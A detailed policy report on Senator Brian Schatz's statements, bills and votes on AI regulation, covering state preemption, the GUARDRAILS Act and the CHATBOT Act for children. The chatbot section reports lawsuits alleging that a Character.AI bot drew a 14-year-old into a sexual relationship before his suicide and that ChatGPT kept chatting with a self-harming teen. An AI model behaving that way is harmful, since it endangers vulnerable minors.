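# Brian Schatz's public statements and votes on AI regulation

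## Schatz's role in the Senate and his first positions on AI

Brian Schatz, a Democrat, has represented Hawaii in the US Senate since December 2012, when the state's governor appointed him to the seat of the late Daniel Inouye. He has worked on artificial intelligence since at least 2017, five years before the release of ChatGPT. His best-known proposal would require labels on AI-generated content. He introduced it as a bill in 2023 and again in June 2026 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency*, 2026). He has addressed other areas of AI regulation through bills, votes, letters and hearings.

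### His seat on the Commerce Committee

Schatz sits on the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which under Senate rules handles interstate commerce, communications, consumer protection and science policy. It oversees the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards. Bills that would put duties on AI companies therefore tend to go there. Bills about the government's own use of AI usually go to other committees, as the one that became Schatz's first AI law did.

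*Winning the AI Race* (2025), the official transcript of a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on May 8, 2025, lists Schatz third among the committee's Democrats, behind Maria Cantwell of Washington and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota. He was the ranking member (the minority party's senior member) of the subcommittee on communications and technology in 2017 and still in 2020.

Seniority gives a senator less power in the minority. The chair, Ted Cruz (R-Texas) since 2025, picks the subjects of hearings and decides which bills the committee votes on. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) presented that hearing as a study of how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed innovation. A senior Democrat can question the witnesses, send them written questions for the printed record, and offer amendments when a bill comes up, but he cannot put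 a bill on the committee's agenda.

### What the different records can show

The firmest evidence of a senator's position is a roll-call vote on a narrow question, with each senator's choice recorded by name. The Senate held such a vote in 2025 on a proposed ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws. Schatz's own AI in Government Act passed in 2020 as part of a package funding the whole government, so a senator's vote on that package is almost no evidence of their position on AI.

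Many bills pass the Senate without a roll-call vote, by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. This procedure doesn't record individual votes, so it shows only that Schatz did not block the bill. Committees often approve bills by voice vote, which also leaves no record of how each member voted. When a committee does call the roll, absent members may be able to vote by proxy.

Schatz chooses which bills to sponsor. A lead sponsor normally helps write the text, while a cosponsor signs on to someone else's bill and may like its aim better than its details. Neither risks much, since few bills become law. Letters to companies, such as one he led to OpenAI in 2024, are good evidence of what worried him at the time, but they are not binding. Hearing transcripts record his own words, but he may ask a question to test the witness rather than to state his view, and a few minutes leave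 little room for qualification. Interviews give him more room, though the outlet chooses what to print.

### From a federal commission to the AI in Government Act

Schatz gave an early and fairly full account of his position at a subcommittee hearing on December 12, 2017 (transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Digital Decision-Making*, 2019). He said it was "hard to believe that there is no AI policy at the Federal level". He argued that the government should not buy or use an AI system if it cannot explain how the system works, especially one that makes decisions about citizens' lives.

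He also announced that he would introduce a bill to create an independent federal commission on AI. The commission would coordinate the sixteen or more agencies that govern the technology's use and consider ethical questions that existing law leaves open. For example, employers may not ask applicants about their religion or race, but hiring software that mines social media might infer both. Schatz said many existing statutes worked "just fine" for AI but some were outdated, and he pointed to a 1986 computer fraud law that governs the scraping of websites for training data.

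Two witnesses argued against AI-specific rules. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, said that when AI is used in an activity the government already regulates, the existing regulator need only adjust its rules, as the Department of Transportation was doing for self-driving cars. He added that developers could reduce bias with better data and algorithms, and that the usual alternative to AI is a person, who also makes mistakes. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, argued mainly that American competitiveness would depend on how fast industries adopted AI.

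Schatz told Castro that he did not see the goal as racing "as fast as we can in all sectors without regard to consequences". He said more data was close to a pure good in health care and farming but "extremely tricky" in criminal justice. His example was predictive policing, in which software trained on where crime occurred in the past sends officers back to the same places, they find more crime there, and the cycle repeats. If the vendor keeps the model secret, the police department cannot tell whether the model relies on information the law would forbid officers to use.

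That is a fair answer to Felten, because a regulator can hardly adjust its rules to a system it cannot inspect. Felten granted part of the point, agreeing that technology provides the tools but institutions have to use them. He also wanted new structures to strengthen AI expertise across government, which is close to what Schatz had in mind for the commission.

The privacy group EPIC reported the same plan that month in *Support for Bills Establishing Oversight of AI Grows in Congress* (2017), alongside Cantwell's bill for an AI committee inside the Commerce Department. *Washington's growing AI anxiety*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, treated both proposals as ways to build up the government's expertise, and neither would by itself have regulated anybody.

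What Schatz introduced in 2018, with the Republicans Cory Gardner and Rob Portman, was the AI in Government Act, which dealt only with federal agencies. He brought it back in May 2019. The text published by U.S. Congress as *To authorize an AI Center of Excellence within the General Services Administration* (2020) lists him as lead sponsor and shows that the bill went through the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. It became law on December 27, 2020. The enacted text, in AGORA's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), an entry in a database of AI laws, put duties on several parts of the government:

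- The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, had to run an AI Center of Excellence to advise agencies and publish information about their AI projects. That section was to lapse after five years.
- The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that directs agency management, had 270 days to issue a memorandum on buying and using AI. The memorandum had to recommend ways to remove barriers to adoption while protecting civil liberties, and identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects. Updates were to follow every two years for a decade.
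- Each agency then had 180 days to publish a plan for following the memorandum, or a written statement that it neither used AI nor expected to.
- The Office of Personnel Management had 18 months to define the skills that AI jobs need, create or update a job category for them, and forecast how many such employees each agency would require.

The law did not enact the rule Schatz had proposed in 2017. An agency could still buy a system it could not explain, so long as its plan was consistent with the memorandum. The law was at least as much about getting agencies to use AI as about restraining them, and Schatz presented it that way. In his office's December 2020 release, *Schatz, Gardner, Portman, Peters, Klobuchar Bill To Improve Federal Government's Use*, he said agencies could now "take full advantage of these new technologies" and do so responsibly. His office also promised in the release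 an advisory board on AI policy, which the enacted text does not contain.

The commission proposal returned in June 2023 as the National AI Commission Act, a House bill from Ted Lieu (D-California), Ken Buck (R-Colorado) and Anna Eshoo (D-California). The bill would have had twenty experts draft a comprehensive framework for regulating AI, according to the law firm Mintz's *National AI Commission Act* (2023). The headline of the announcement, the Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (2023), names Schatz among those introducing the legislation, but the text says only that he "will be introducing" a Senate companion. No such Senate bill has turned up. The American Institute of Physics's tracker, AIP's *National AI Commission Act* (2023), lists no action on the House bill after its introduction.

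In the announcement, Schatz said "we need a better understanding" of how to use these technologies responsibly. Public Citizen, a consumer group, welcomed the bill as a step toward regulation and perhaps a new agency. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, praised lawmakers for understanding AI before considering how to regulate it. Their endorsements suggest that the bill committed no one to much, and both groups could support it because it left the hard choices for later.

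### Rules for companies

Schatz had already backed binding rules on private business. In 2019 he cosponsored a bill by Roy Blunt (R-Missouri) to stop certain companies from using facial recognition to identify or track people without their consent, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *The Game Is Afoot* (2019).

He has also cosponsored at least three versions of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, led by Ron Wyden (D-Oregon). The bill would have the FTC require companies to carry out impact assessments, which study how automated systems affect people when they make or shape important decisions. Elizabeth Warren gave jobs, loans, housing and education as examples of such decisions in a statement released by Wyden's office (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2023). *Lawmakers Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act* (Hendrix, 2022) lists Schatz among the cosponsors of the February 2022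 version, which would also have set up a Bureau of Technology inside the FTC. He cosponsored the bill again in September 2023 and on June 25, 2025, the latter time as an original cosponsor (*Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, U.S. Congress, 2025).

The 2023 bill helps show what his committee seat could achieve. All twelve sponsors were Democrats, and the Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee while Cantwell, also a Democrat, was chair. The history in LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) ends with that referral, so Republican control does not fully explain why the idea has stalled.

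Cruz argued against impact assessments in written questions after a hearing on September 12, 2023, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He was responding to Victoria Espinel of BSA, a software industry group, who had recommended yearly assessments for high-risk uses of AI. Cruz wrote that such assessments reminded him of the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their projects, and that being widely used did not make them good policy. In the same record, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that most proposals define AI so broadly that they would cover everyday tools such as autocorrect. Wyden's bill partly avoids Huddleston's problem by concentrating on important decisions, but it doesn't resolve Cruz's objection, because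 nobody could know before trying the assessments whether they would change companies' conduct or only produce paperwork.

Schatz is not on the attendance list for that hearing, and the transcript contains no statement by him, but he sent written questions to all four witnesses. His questions to Espinel were about disclosing AI-generated content.

In 2024 he spoke at a reception held by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with AI's gravest risks. His office published no text of the remarks. In the accompanying release from his office, *Schatz Meets With White House Science And Tech Director*, he said AI "carries immense risk" and that companies should be "following through on their safety commitments". There he called on firms to keep promises they had made voluntarily but did not ask for a law.

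### The hearing of May 8, 2025

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for rules on AI. By the spring of 2025, the industry had become warier of regulation. Altman and executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave came to the Commerce Committee to press for as little of it as possible, Axios reported in *AI leaders make their hands-off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025).

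Cruz opened by comparing AI to the early internet. He argued that Congress had regulated the internet lightly in the 1990s, and that the American economy, about the size of Europe's in 1993, had since become more than 50 percent larger than Europe's, thanks to technology and shale. He warned that state legislatures were copying European and Biden-era ideas that would burden startups with compliance costs. When he asked how a European-style system of prior government approval would affect the country's position against China, Altman called the prospect "disastrous". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) endorsed Cruz's argument the same day and asked for one national policy instead of a patchwork of state rules.

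Schatz spoke next and said he did not think anybody "even on this side of the dais" was proposing European-style preapproval, which requires a company to get official permission before it releases a product. He had said much the same about European-style regulation in general at the 2017 hearing. Rejecting preapproval still leaves room for testing requirements, disclosure duties and penalties for harm. Schatz added that most people understood that some guardrails were necessary, and he asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough for now.

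Altman replied "No," adding that some policy was good but could easily go too far. This was a public concession to Schatz from the head of the best-known AI company, but it settled very little because neither man named a rule he would accept. Schatz then turned to the race with China, which he said was worth winning so that "American values prevail internationally" and not merely for commercial advantage.

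Schatz was more definite that companies should pay for the data they train on. He called that data "human innovation, human creativity" and said "we got to pay people for their knowledge". He feared that if companies did not pay, people would stop producing new work and the models would stop improving. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, answered that copyright protects an author's expression but leaves ideas free for others to use, so the argument is over where to draw the line between them. Schatz agreed that this was the tension but did not say where he would draw the line.

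For his last question, Schatz gave Altman and Smith fifteen seconds each for "some cheerleading" about AI in public services. He said he was "quite excited" by the thought that people might one day forget what it was like to wait on the phone for the Department of Veterans Affairs.

Afterward, he sent harder written questions to AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su. He asked what the company did to prevent theft of its technology and keep its chips out of the wrong hands, whether those practices were standard in the industry, and how to make sure competitors followed them. Su described how AMD screened customers, and recommended encouraging other firms to do the same and giving the government enough resources to enforce the export rules evenly. When he asked her to name the greatest national security threat from China's use of AI, she wrote that AMD was "not in a position" to identify one.

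## Whether states may regulate AI

On May 13, 2025, five days after the hearing with Altman, a House committee approved the proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Schatz opposed it and, later, an executive order by President Trump with a similar aim. He objected mainly that the federal government would override state laws without replacing them, so it is unclear whether he would oppose preemption if Congress passed its own AI rules.

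### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

The House provision covered state laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, according to Cantwell's account in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. Republicans put it in a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority, so Democrats could not filibuster it. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that by then the moratorium applied to state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce and exempted laws that impose criminal penalties.

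The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are mainly about policy out of reconciliation bills, so Cruz made the moratorium a condition on federal money. Under the Senate text of June 5, states would have to accept a ten-year moratorium to receive funds from a broadband access program. Inside Privacy, a blog from the law firm Covington, described the condition as covering additional money from the program. Cantwell argued that the condition held the full $42 billion hostage, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

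Schatz told Axios (2025) on June 17 that he couldn't imagine the provision fitting the rules for reconciliation. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, had not yet decided whether it could stay in. "It's clearly policy. It's also nuts," Schatz said. He said it would be different "if we were doing a thing and pre-empting other things", but that Congress had not shown it could make laws on AI, and "failing that, we should let states take action".

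Schatz was wrong about the procedure, because the parliamentarian concluded that Cruz's version complied with the Byrd Rule. Opponents therefore had to vote it down. Their supporters outside the Senate included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy.

One of the Republican critics, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, then negotiated a compromise with Cruz. According to Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, it would have cut the pause to five years, kept the broadband condition, and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses. EPIC (2025) pointed out that the exemption covered only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. States might therefore still have been unable to enforce the laws Blackburn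 wanted to save, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects artists' voices from AI misuse. The Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group, warned that disputes over what counted as a burden could lead to many lawsuits and a new patchwork of state rules.

Blackburn backed out less than 24 hours after making the deal. In a floor speech she listed bills on privacy and AI fakes that Congress had failed to pass, and said the states had acted instead. She and Cantwell offered an amendment to strike the whole provision.

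The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to strike the proposed moratorium on state AI laws (Record Vote 363, in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360*, 2025). *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) identifies Thom Tillis (R-North Carolina) as the only senator who voted against the amendment. Schatz therefore voted for it.

Cruz also voted to remove his own proposal, having urged the chamber to do so once the deal collapsed. Cantwell said the result would let senators work together on a federal framework. Blackburn was also open to preemption. In her statement, she said Congress could not block state laws until it passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. In March 2026, she released her own draft legislation, which would override at least some state AI laws, according to Biometric Update's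 *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

Only one senator voted the other way, so the vote barely distinguishes Schatz from his colleagues. It shows that he opposed this moratorium in this bill. His remark to Axios two weeks earlier is better evidence of his view of preemption, because he gave a reason and spoke while the provision could still have passed. No comment by him on the result has turned up.

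### The executive order and the GUARDRAILS Act

Supporters of preemption soon tried again. On September 10, 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, discussed preemption with Cruz at a Commerce subcommittee hearing. "We do not believe in allowing this patchwork to go forward," Kratsios said, according to Roll Call (2025).

Schatz made no remarks at the hearing. He does not sit on that subcommittee, and the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), does not list him among the senators present or the five who sent written questions. Klobuchar and Edward Markey (D-Massachusetts) attended although they don't sit on the subcommittee either, but senators often skip the hearings of subcommittees they don't belong to, so his absence is not evidence of his view.

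That fall, technology companies, with support from the White House's AI adviser, pressed lawmakers to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill. On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the bill "wasn't the best place" for it (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025).

Trump signed his executive order on December 11. It directed the attorney general to lead a task force that would identify state AI laws and challenge them in court, MeriTalk reported, and Trump also sought to withhold some federal funds from states that regulated AI. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law, so states could still pass and enforce AI laws, but they risked being sued or losing federal money.

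In *Schatz Statement On Trump Order Banning States From Regulating AI*, published by his office, Senator Brian Schatz called it "absurd and dangerous" to prevent states from protecting people against real harms. He said Congress had a responsibility to get the technology right "and quickly", but "states must be allowed to act in the public ...". He promised to work "in the coming days" on a bill to repeal Trump's order.

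Schatz took more than three months to introduce the bill, which he did on March 26, 2026. He called it the GUARDRAILS Act, an acronym built on the phrase "Americans' Right to Decide". By then his wording was closer to what the order could do. In December he had described the order as "preventing" states from regulating, and his office's headline called it a ban. In the March release, *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation To Repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2026), he objected to "discouraging" states and said they "must not be penalized" for acting in the meantime. The headline still called the order a moratorium.

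The U.S. Senate's *GUARDRAILS Act* has a single operative section, which says the order "shall have no force or effect" and would bar agencies from spending federal money to carry it out. The bill would not guarantee states any power to regulate AI or limit what Congress could preempt later. A senator could therefore vote for it while wanting a national standard and objecting only to a president discouraging state laws without one.

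Five Democrats cosponsored the bill: Chris Coons and Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware, Chris Murphy of Connecticut, Tammy Duckworth of Illinois and Andy Kim of New Jersey. No Republican had joined them, according to AIP's *Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans' Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards* (2026). Murphy said in a release from his office that Trump cared only about the profits of his "billionaire buddies in the AI industry". Schatz did not make that accusation in his own statement.

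Don Beyer (D-Virginia) had introduced the companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8031* (2026), on March 20, with Ted Lieu and Doris Matsui among its many cosponsors. The Senate referred Schatz's version to the Commerce Committee, and it had gone no further by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 4216* (2026). Its prospects there are poor with Cruz as chair, and Trump could veto it even if both chambers passed it, so for now it mainly records its sponsors' position.

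### The case for one national rule

In November 2025, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of fifty state regimes (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). A company may offer the same AI model in every state, and if two states set different rules, it has to build separate versions or follow the stricter rule everywhere. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* that experience with other digital technologies had shown such a patchwork to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

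Kratsios also told the September hearing that differing state laws give "more power" to large companies, which have the resources to comply. This is plausible, because studying fifty statutes costs a ten-person startup about as much as it costs Microsoft. Large companies have also lobbied for preemption, so they evidently expect to gain from it, but Kratsios could still be right about startups.

Opponents of state AI laws also cite competition with China. In ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025), Daniel Castro, who had debated Schatz at the 2017 hearing, called the 99–1 vote a major setback. He argued that China was pursuing a coordinated national strategy and that the United States must not "shackle" its companies with conflicting laws. Cruz told the September hearing that if China won, the world would risk "an order built on surveillance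 and coercion". The White House also objected to conflicting state laws in March 2026, saying that its AI policy framework could succeed "only if it is applied uniformly across the United States", as quoted in Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*.

In his statements on preemption, Schatz has not disputed that differing state laws cost companies money, and he told Altman in May 2025 that the race with China was worth winning. He objected that the moratorium would have suspended state AI laws for ten years without first creating a national standard. Companies would have gone from many sets of AI rules to almost none.

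Cruz would deny that this leaves a gap. In September, he said judges already apply consumer protection, negligence, contract and copyright law to AI, and "conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI". He was defending a different bill, the Sandbox Act, which would let companies seek two-year waivers from federal rules, but his argument applies here too. Schatz had conceded part of this argument in 2017, when he said many existing statutes worked "just fine" for AI. But general laws don't cover everything, as Blackburn's list of failed bills suggests.

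The two sides also disagree about what would push Congress to act. The trade association TechNet argued that a pause on state regulation would help Congress build its own framework. But a pause could just as easily have removed the pressure to finish one, since companies already free of state AI laws would have little reason to accept federal ones. The events of 2026 fit the second account better. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in June the White House was offering to support bills on children's online safety and deepfakes in exchange for preempting some state AI laws, and that the administration was "feeling the heat" because states were passing stronger laws. Congress had also failed for more than a decade to pass a comprehensive privacy law, so Schatz had good reason to doubt that a federal AI law would soon follow a moratorium.

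Others have attacked the patchwork argument more directly than he has. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that it "bears little resemblance to reality" because the states that have acted are in effect setting national standards. If so, companies face less conflict among state laws than Cruz suggests, but a few state legislatures are making policy for people who cannot vote them out, which is an argument for a federal law.

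Schatz's case against the moratorium is stronger than the case for it. His case would be much weaker against a serious federal law that also overrode state laws, because he could no longer object that Congress had done nothing.

### Would he accept preemption with a federal law?

Schatz's wording suggests that he might accept federal preemption of state AI laws if Congress passed its own rules. The phrase "in the meantime", which he used in both December and March, implies a period that ends when Congress acts. In June 2025 he had gone a little further, by contrasting the moratorium with a case in which Congress passed its own rules and preempted others. He didn't promise in either case to support preemption, and he didn't say what a federal law would have to contain or which state laws it could override.

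Schatz can want a federal law without supporting preemption, because Congress can set minimum standards and let states exceed them. But companies would get the uniformity that Cruz and Kratsios want only if Congress barred states from going beyond the federal rules.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft House bill, the Great American AI Act. It would require the largest developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, to publish safety plans and undergo independent audits. For three years it would also preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. According to a document from Trahan's office, cited in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, the draft would preempt a California law requiring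 developers to publish summaries of their training data. It would also "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, though state attorneys general could still enforce the standards.

This draft would answer Schatz's June 2025 complaint, since Congress would at last be "doing a thing". Critics thought it gave up too much state authority in return. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, said the draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling and keep legislators from responding to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that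 it would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed its sweeping preemption.

Schatz could raise any of these objections, or he could support the draft, given its three-year limit. He has no known public comment on it or on the Senate negotiators' draft of September 2026, which would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports that by October he was pressing for binding federal safety rules and arguing that AI companies should not regulate themselves. That makes preemption harder for him to avoid, because Republicans may ask for it in return for federal rules.

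Passing a national standard would require the votes of at least seven Senate Democrats, according to *AI & Tech Brief* (2026), a newsletter republished by the Office of Representative Ted Lieu. Cantwell, who did not cosponsor the GUARDRAILS Act, said in the newsletter in March that she was "committed to developing a federal standard that works", but did not endorse preemption. The issue was still unsettled on December 2, 2026, when a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate debated it at a public event (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

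## Protecting people from chatbots, deepfakes and election deception

On April 28, 2026, a month after introducing the GUARDRAILS Act, Schatz and Cruz proposed the CHATBOT Act, which would set federal rules on children's use of AI chatbots. It is Schatz's main proposal for protecting consumers from AI products. He has done less on deepfakes and little on AI in elections.

The bill followed a series of lawsuits by bereaved families, which *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) compares with the legislation. Megan Garcia told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 about her 14-year-old son, who died by suicide after months in a romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. She had believed he was using "something like a video game". The family of Adam Raine, 16, alleges that ChatGPT flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a session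 or alerted his parents. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times.

Schatz cited such reports when he introduced the bill. He added in his office's *Schatz, Cruz Introduce New Bill To Protect Kids On AI Chatbot Platforms* that chatbots were "replacing real life relationships" for some children. He said the bill would give parents better tools and "hold AI companies accountable".

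### What the CHATBOT Act would require

The text introduced in April, the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), sets different rules for children and teenagers:

- A child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account, which gives a parent control of the settings.
- A teenager aged 13 to 17 would need a parent's consent to open an account. The parent could choose a family account. Otherwise the company would lock the main safety settings at their most protective level.
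- Companies would have to close existing accounts that break these rules and delete the personal data, though families would have 90 days to ask for a copy.

With a family account, a parent could limit the child's time on the chatbot and turn off purchases, rewards, notifications and unprompted messages. The parent could also decide how long the chatbot could use what the child has told it, and read a full record of their conversations. The parent would choose whether a teenager has a family account, though Schatz's office described the accounts as "optional for teen users". A parent could therefore insist on reading everything a 17-year-old tells the chatbot, including about trouble at home.

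Some of the bill's protections are looser than they sound. The bill sets no specific number of minutes for its "most protective" daily time limit. Its ban on targeted advertising to minors covers ads based on their personal data but permits ads based on their latest prompt, so a teenager who asks about acne could see an ad for acne cream.

The bill also covers only services whose primary function is to provide a chatbot. Nhando pointed out that this could leave out chatbots built into larger platforms. The consent rule applies when a teenager opens an account, so it would not cover teenagers who use a chatbot without logging in.

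### Enforcement and state laws

Under the April text, the FTC would enforce the whole act. State attorneys general could sue only over the sections on family accounts and teenagers' accounts, so only the FTC could enforce the advertising ban. The April text gives individuals no right to sue, although Nhando wrote that they could, so a family in Garcia's position would still have to rely on other laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) told the Commerce Committee in August that enforcement should stay with public agencies because private lawsuits produce inconsistent results.

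The bill would override state laws only where they conflict with it, and it says states may give children greater protection. But it defines a child as someone under 13, so it is less clear whether stricter state rules for teenagers would stand. Hawaii's own chatbot law requires hourly disclosures to minors, according to Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). The CHATBOT Act would let parents with family accounts decide how often the chatbot reminds a teenager that it is an AI. A company could argue that the two laws conflict whenever a parent chooses an interval longer than an hour.

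Even so, this would preempt far less than the moratorium, since most state chatbot laws would probably survive. The Chamber again asked for a single national standard.

### Committee approval

According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, the committee approved the bill by voice vote on August 5, 2026, along with a substitute text from Cruz, Schatz and John Curtis (R-Utah) and two amendments from Andy Kim. The committee described the support as unanimous. There was no roll call, but Schatz's position is clear because he helped write the bill.

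The substitute addressed a serious weakness. In May, Nhando had observed that neither this bill nor its main rival required a company to act during a crisis, even if its system had flagged hundreds of messages. The amended bill would make companies refer suicidal minors to crisis resources and, if the minor has a family account, notify the parents. Companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from showing minors obscene material or "materially assisting suicide", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. Senator John Curtis's office credited Cruz with taking several ideas from the SAFE KIDS Act, a bill by Curtis and Adam Schiff (D-California).

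With these changes, the bill would regulate how chatbots behave as well as who controls the settings. In April Schatz had talked mostly about tools for parents, but in August he said the bill would "mandate common-sense safeguards" and let parents manage how young children use AI.

Its supporters include the America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, and the American Federation of Teachers. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reported that Cruz said he would seek passage on the Senate floor and keep negotiating with the House. No floor vote has turned up since. The House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, in June. The act's chatbot provisions mainly require companies to tell minors that they are talking to an AI and not a licensed professional.

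The committee also approved the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) that day. KOSA would require online platforms to take reasonable measures against specified harms to minors, such as eating disorders, sexual exploitation and addictive design. The Senate had passed an earlier version 91 to 3 in July 2024, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026), but it stalled in the House. Only Ron Wyden, Mike Lee and Rand Paul voted no, so Schatz did not vote against it. Readers can infer little about any one senator from a vote this lopsided, or from the 99–1 vote on the moratorium.

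Liu's account of the August session quotes Cruz, Cantwell and Blackburn but does not mention Schatz, so his two written statements are the best guide to his reasons for backing the CHATBOT Act.

### The GUARD Act

The main rival is the GUARD Act, by Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut), which the Judiciary Committee approved unanimously on April 30. It would ban minors from using AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. Companies would have to verify users' ages, possibly with government identification, and could not rely on a birth date the user types in. The bill would also make it a crime to offer chatbots that draw minors into sexual content or urge them to harm themselves.

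Federal and state attorneys general would enforce the GUARD Act, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. States could keep laws that protect users at least as well. Schatz does not sit on the Judiciary Committee and is not among the 19 cosponsors listed in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026). His absence from the list doesn't show that he opposes the bill, since Cruz voted for it while sponsoring a bill of his own.

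The best argument for the GUARD Act is that children lie about their age. The CHATBOT Act explicitly does not require age verification, so its parental controls reach only users the company knows to be minors. Nhando argued that a child who gives a false age "largely falls outside" the bill, and that, according to the lawsuits, minors got onto chatbots this way.

The gap is somewhat narrower than that, because the CHATBOT Act also counts what a reasonable company would have known. If a user kept mentioning eighth-grade homework, the company could not safely rely on the birth date the user had entered. But regulators would have to prove what the company should have known case by case, usually after the harm, and parents who don't know about an account cannot supervise it.

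The best argument against the GUARD Act is that it would have to check everyone's age to identify children. Alex Padilla (D-California) voted for the bill but said there were still concerns about "potential privacy and security risks" from age verification, according to the Miami Herald's *Chatbot bills look to address safety fears as midterms loom* (2026). Stored identity documents would be a valuable target for hackers.

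The ban could also cover chatbots other than companions. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that the original definition would "easily sweep in general-purpose tools like ChatGPT", and that companies facing large fines would block minors entirely. Cruz, who voted for the bill but said it still needed revisions, described the ban as covering all chatbots. Hawley replied that companies could still offer minors age-appropriate chatbots for learning and leisure.

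Schatz has not publicly compared the two bills, but he has one recorded vote on age verification. At the August session, the Commerce Committee voted 15 to 13 for the SCREEN Act, which would make pornography sites check their users' ages. All 28 members voted, and they split along party lines, so Schatz was among the 13 Democrats against. Cantwell said she couldn't support the bill "as written". Schatz may have had similar reasons, so his vote doesn't prove that he rejects age checks in general.

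Combining the bills would probably protect children better than either one alone. The CHATBOT Act covers ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT, which the Raine family blames for their son's death, and the GUARD Act deals more directly with the companion chatbots that Garcia described.

### Free speech and privacy

Courts have struck down many state laws on children's online safety under the First Amendment. In Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*, committee staff said they wanted a bill that could become law without being struck down too. They had shown the bill to AI companies and expected to make changes. In keeping with that caution, the April text requires no age verification or government identification, and most of its controls concern time, notifications and spending rather than what a chatbot may say.

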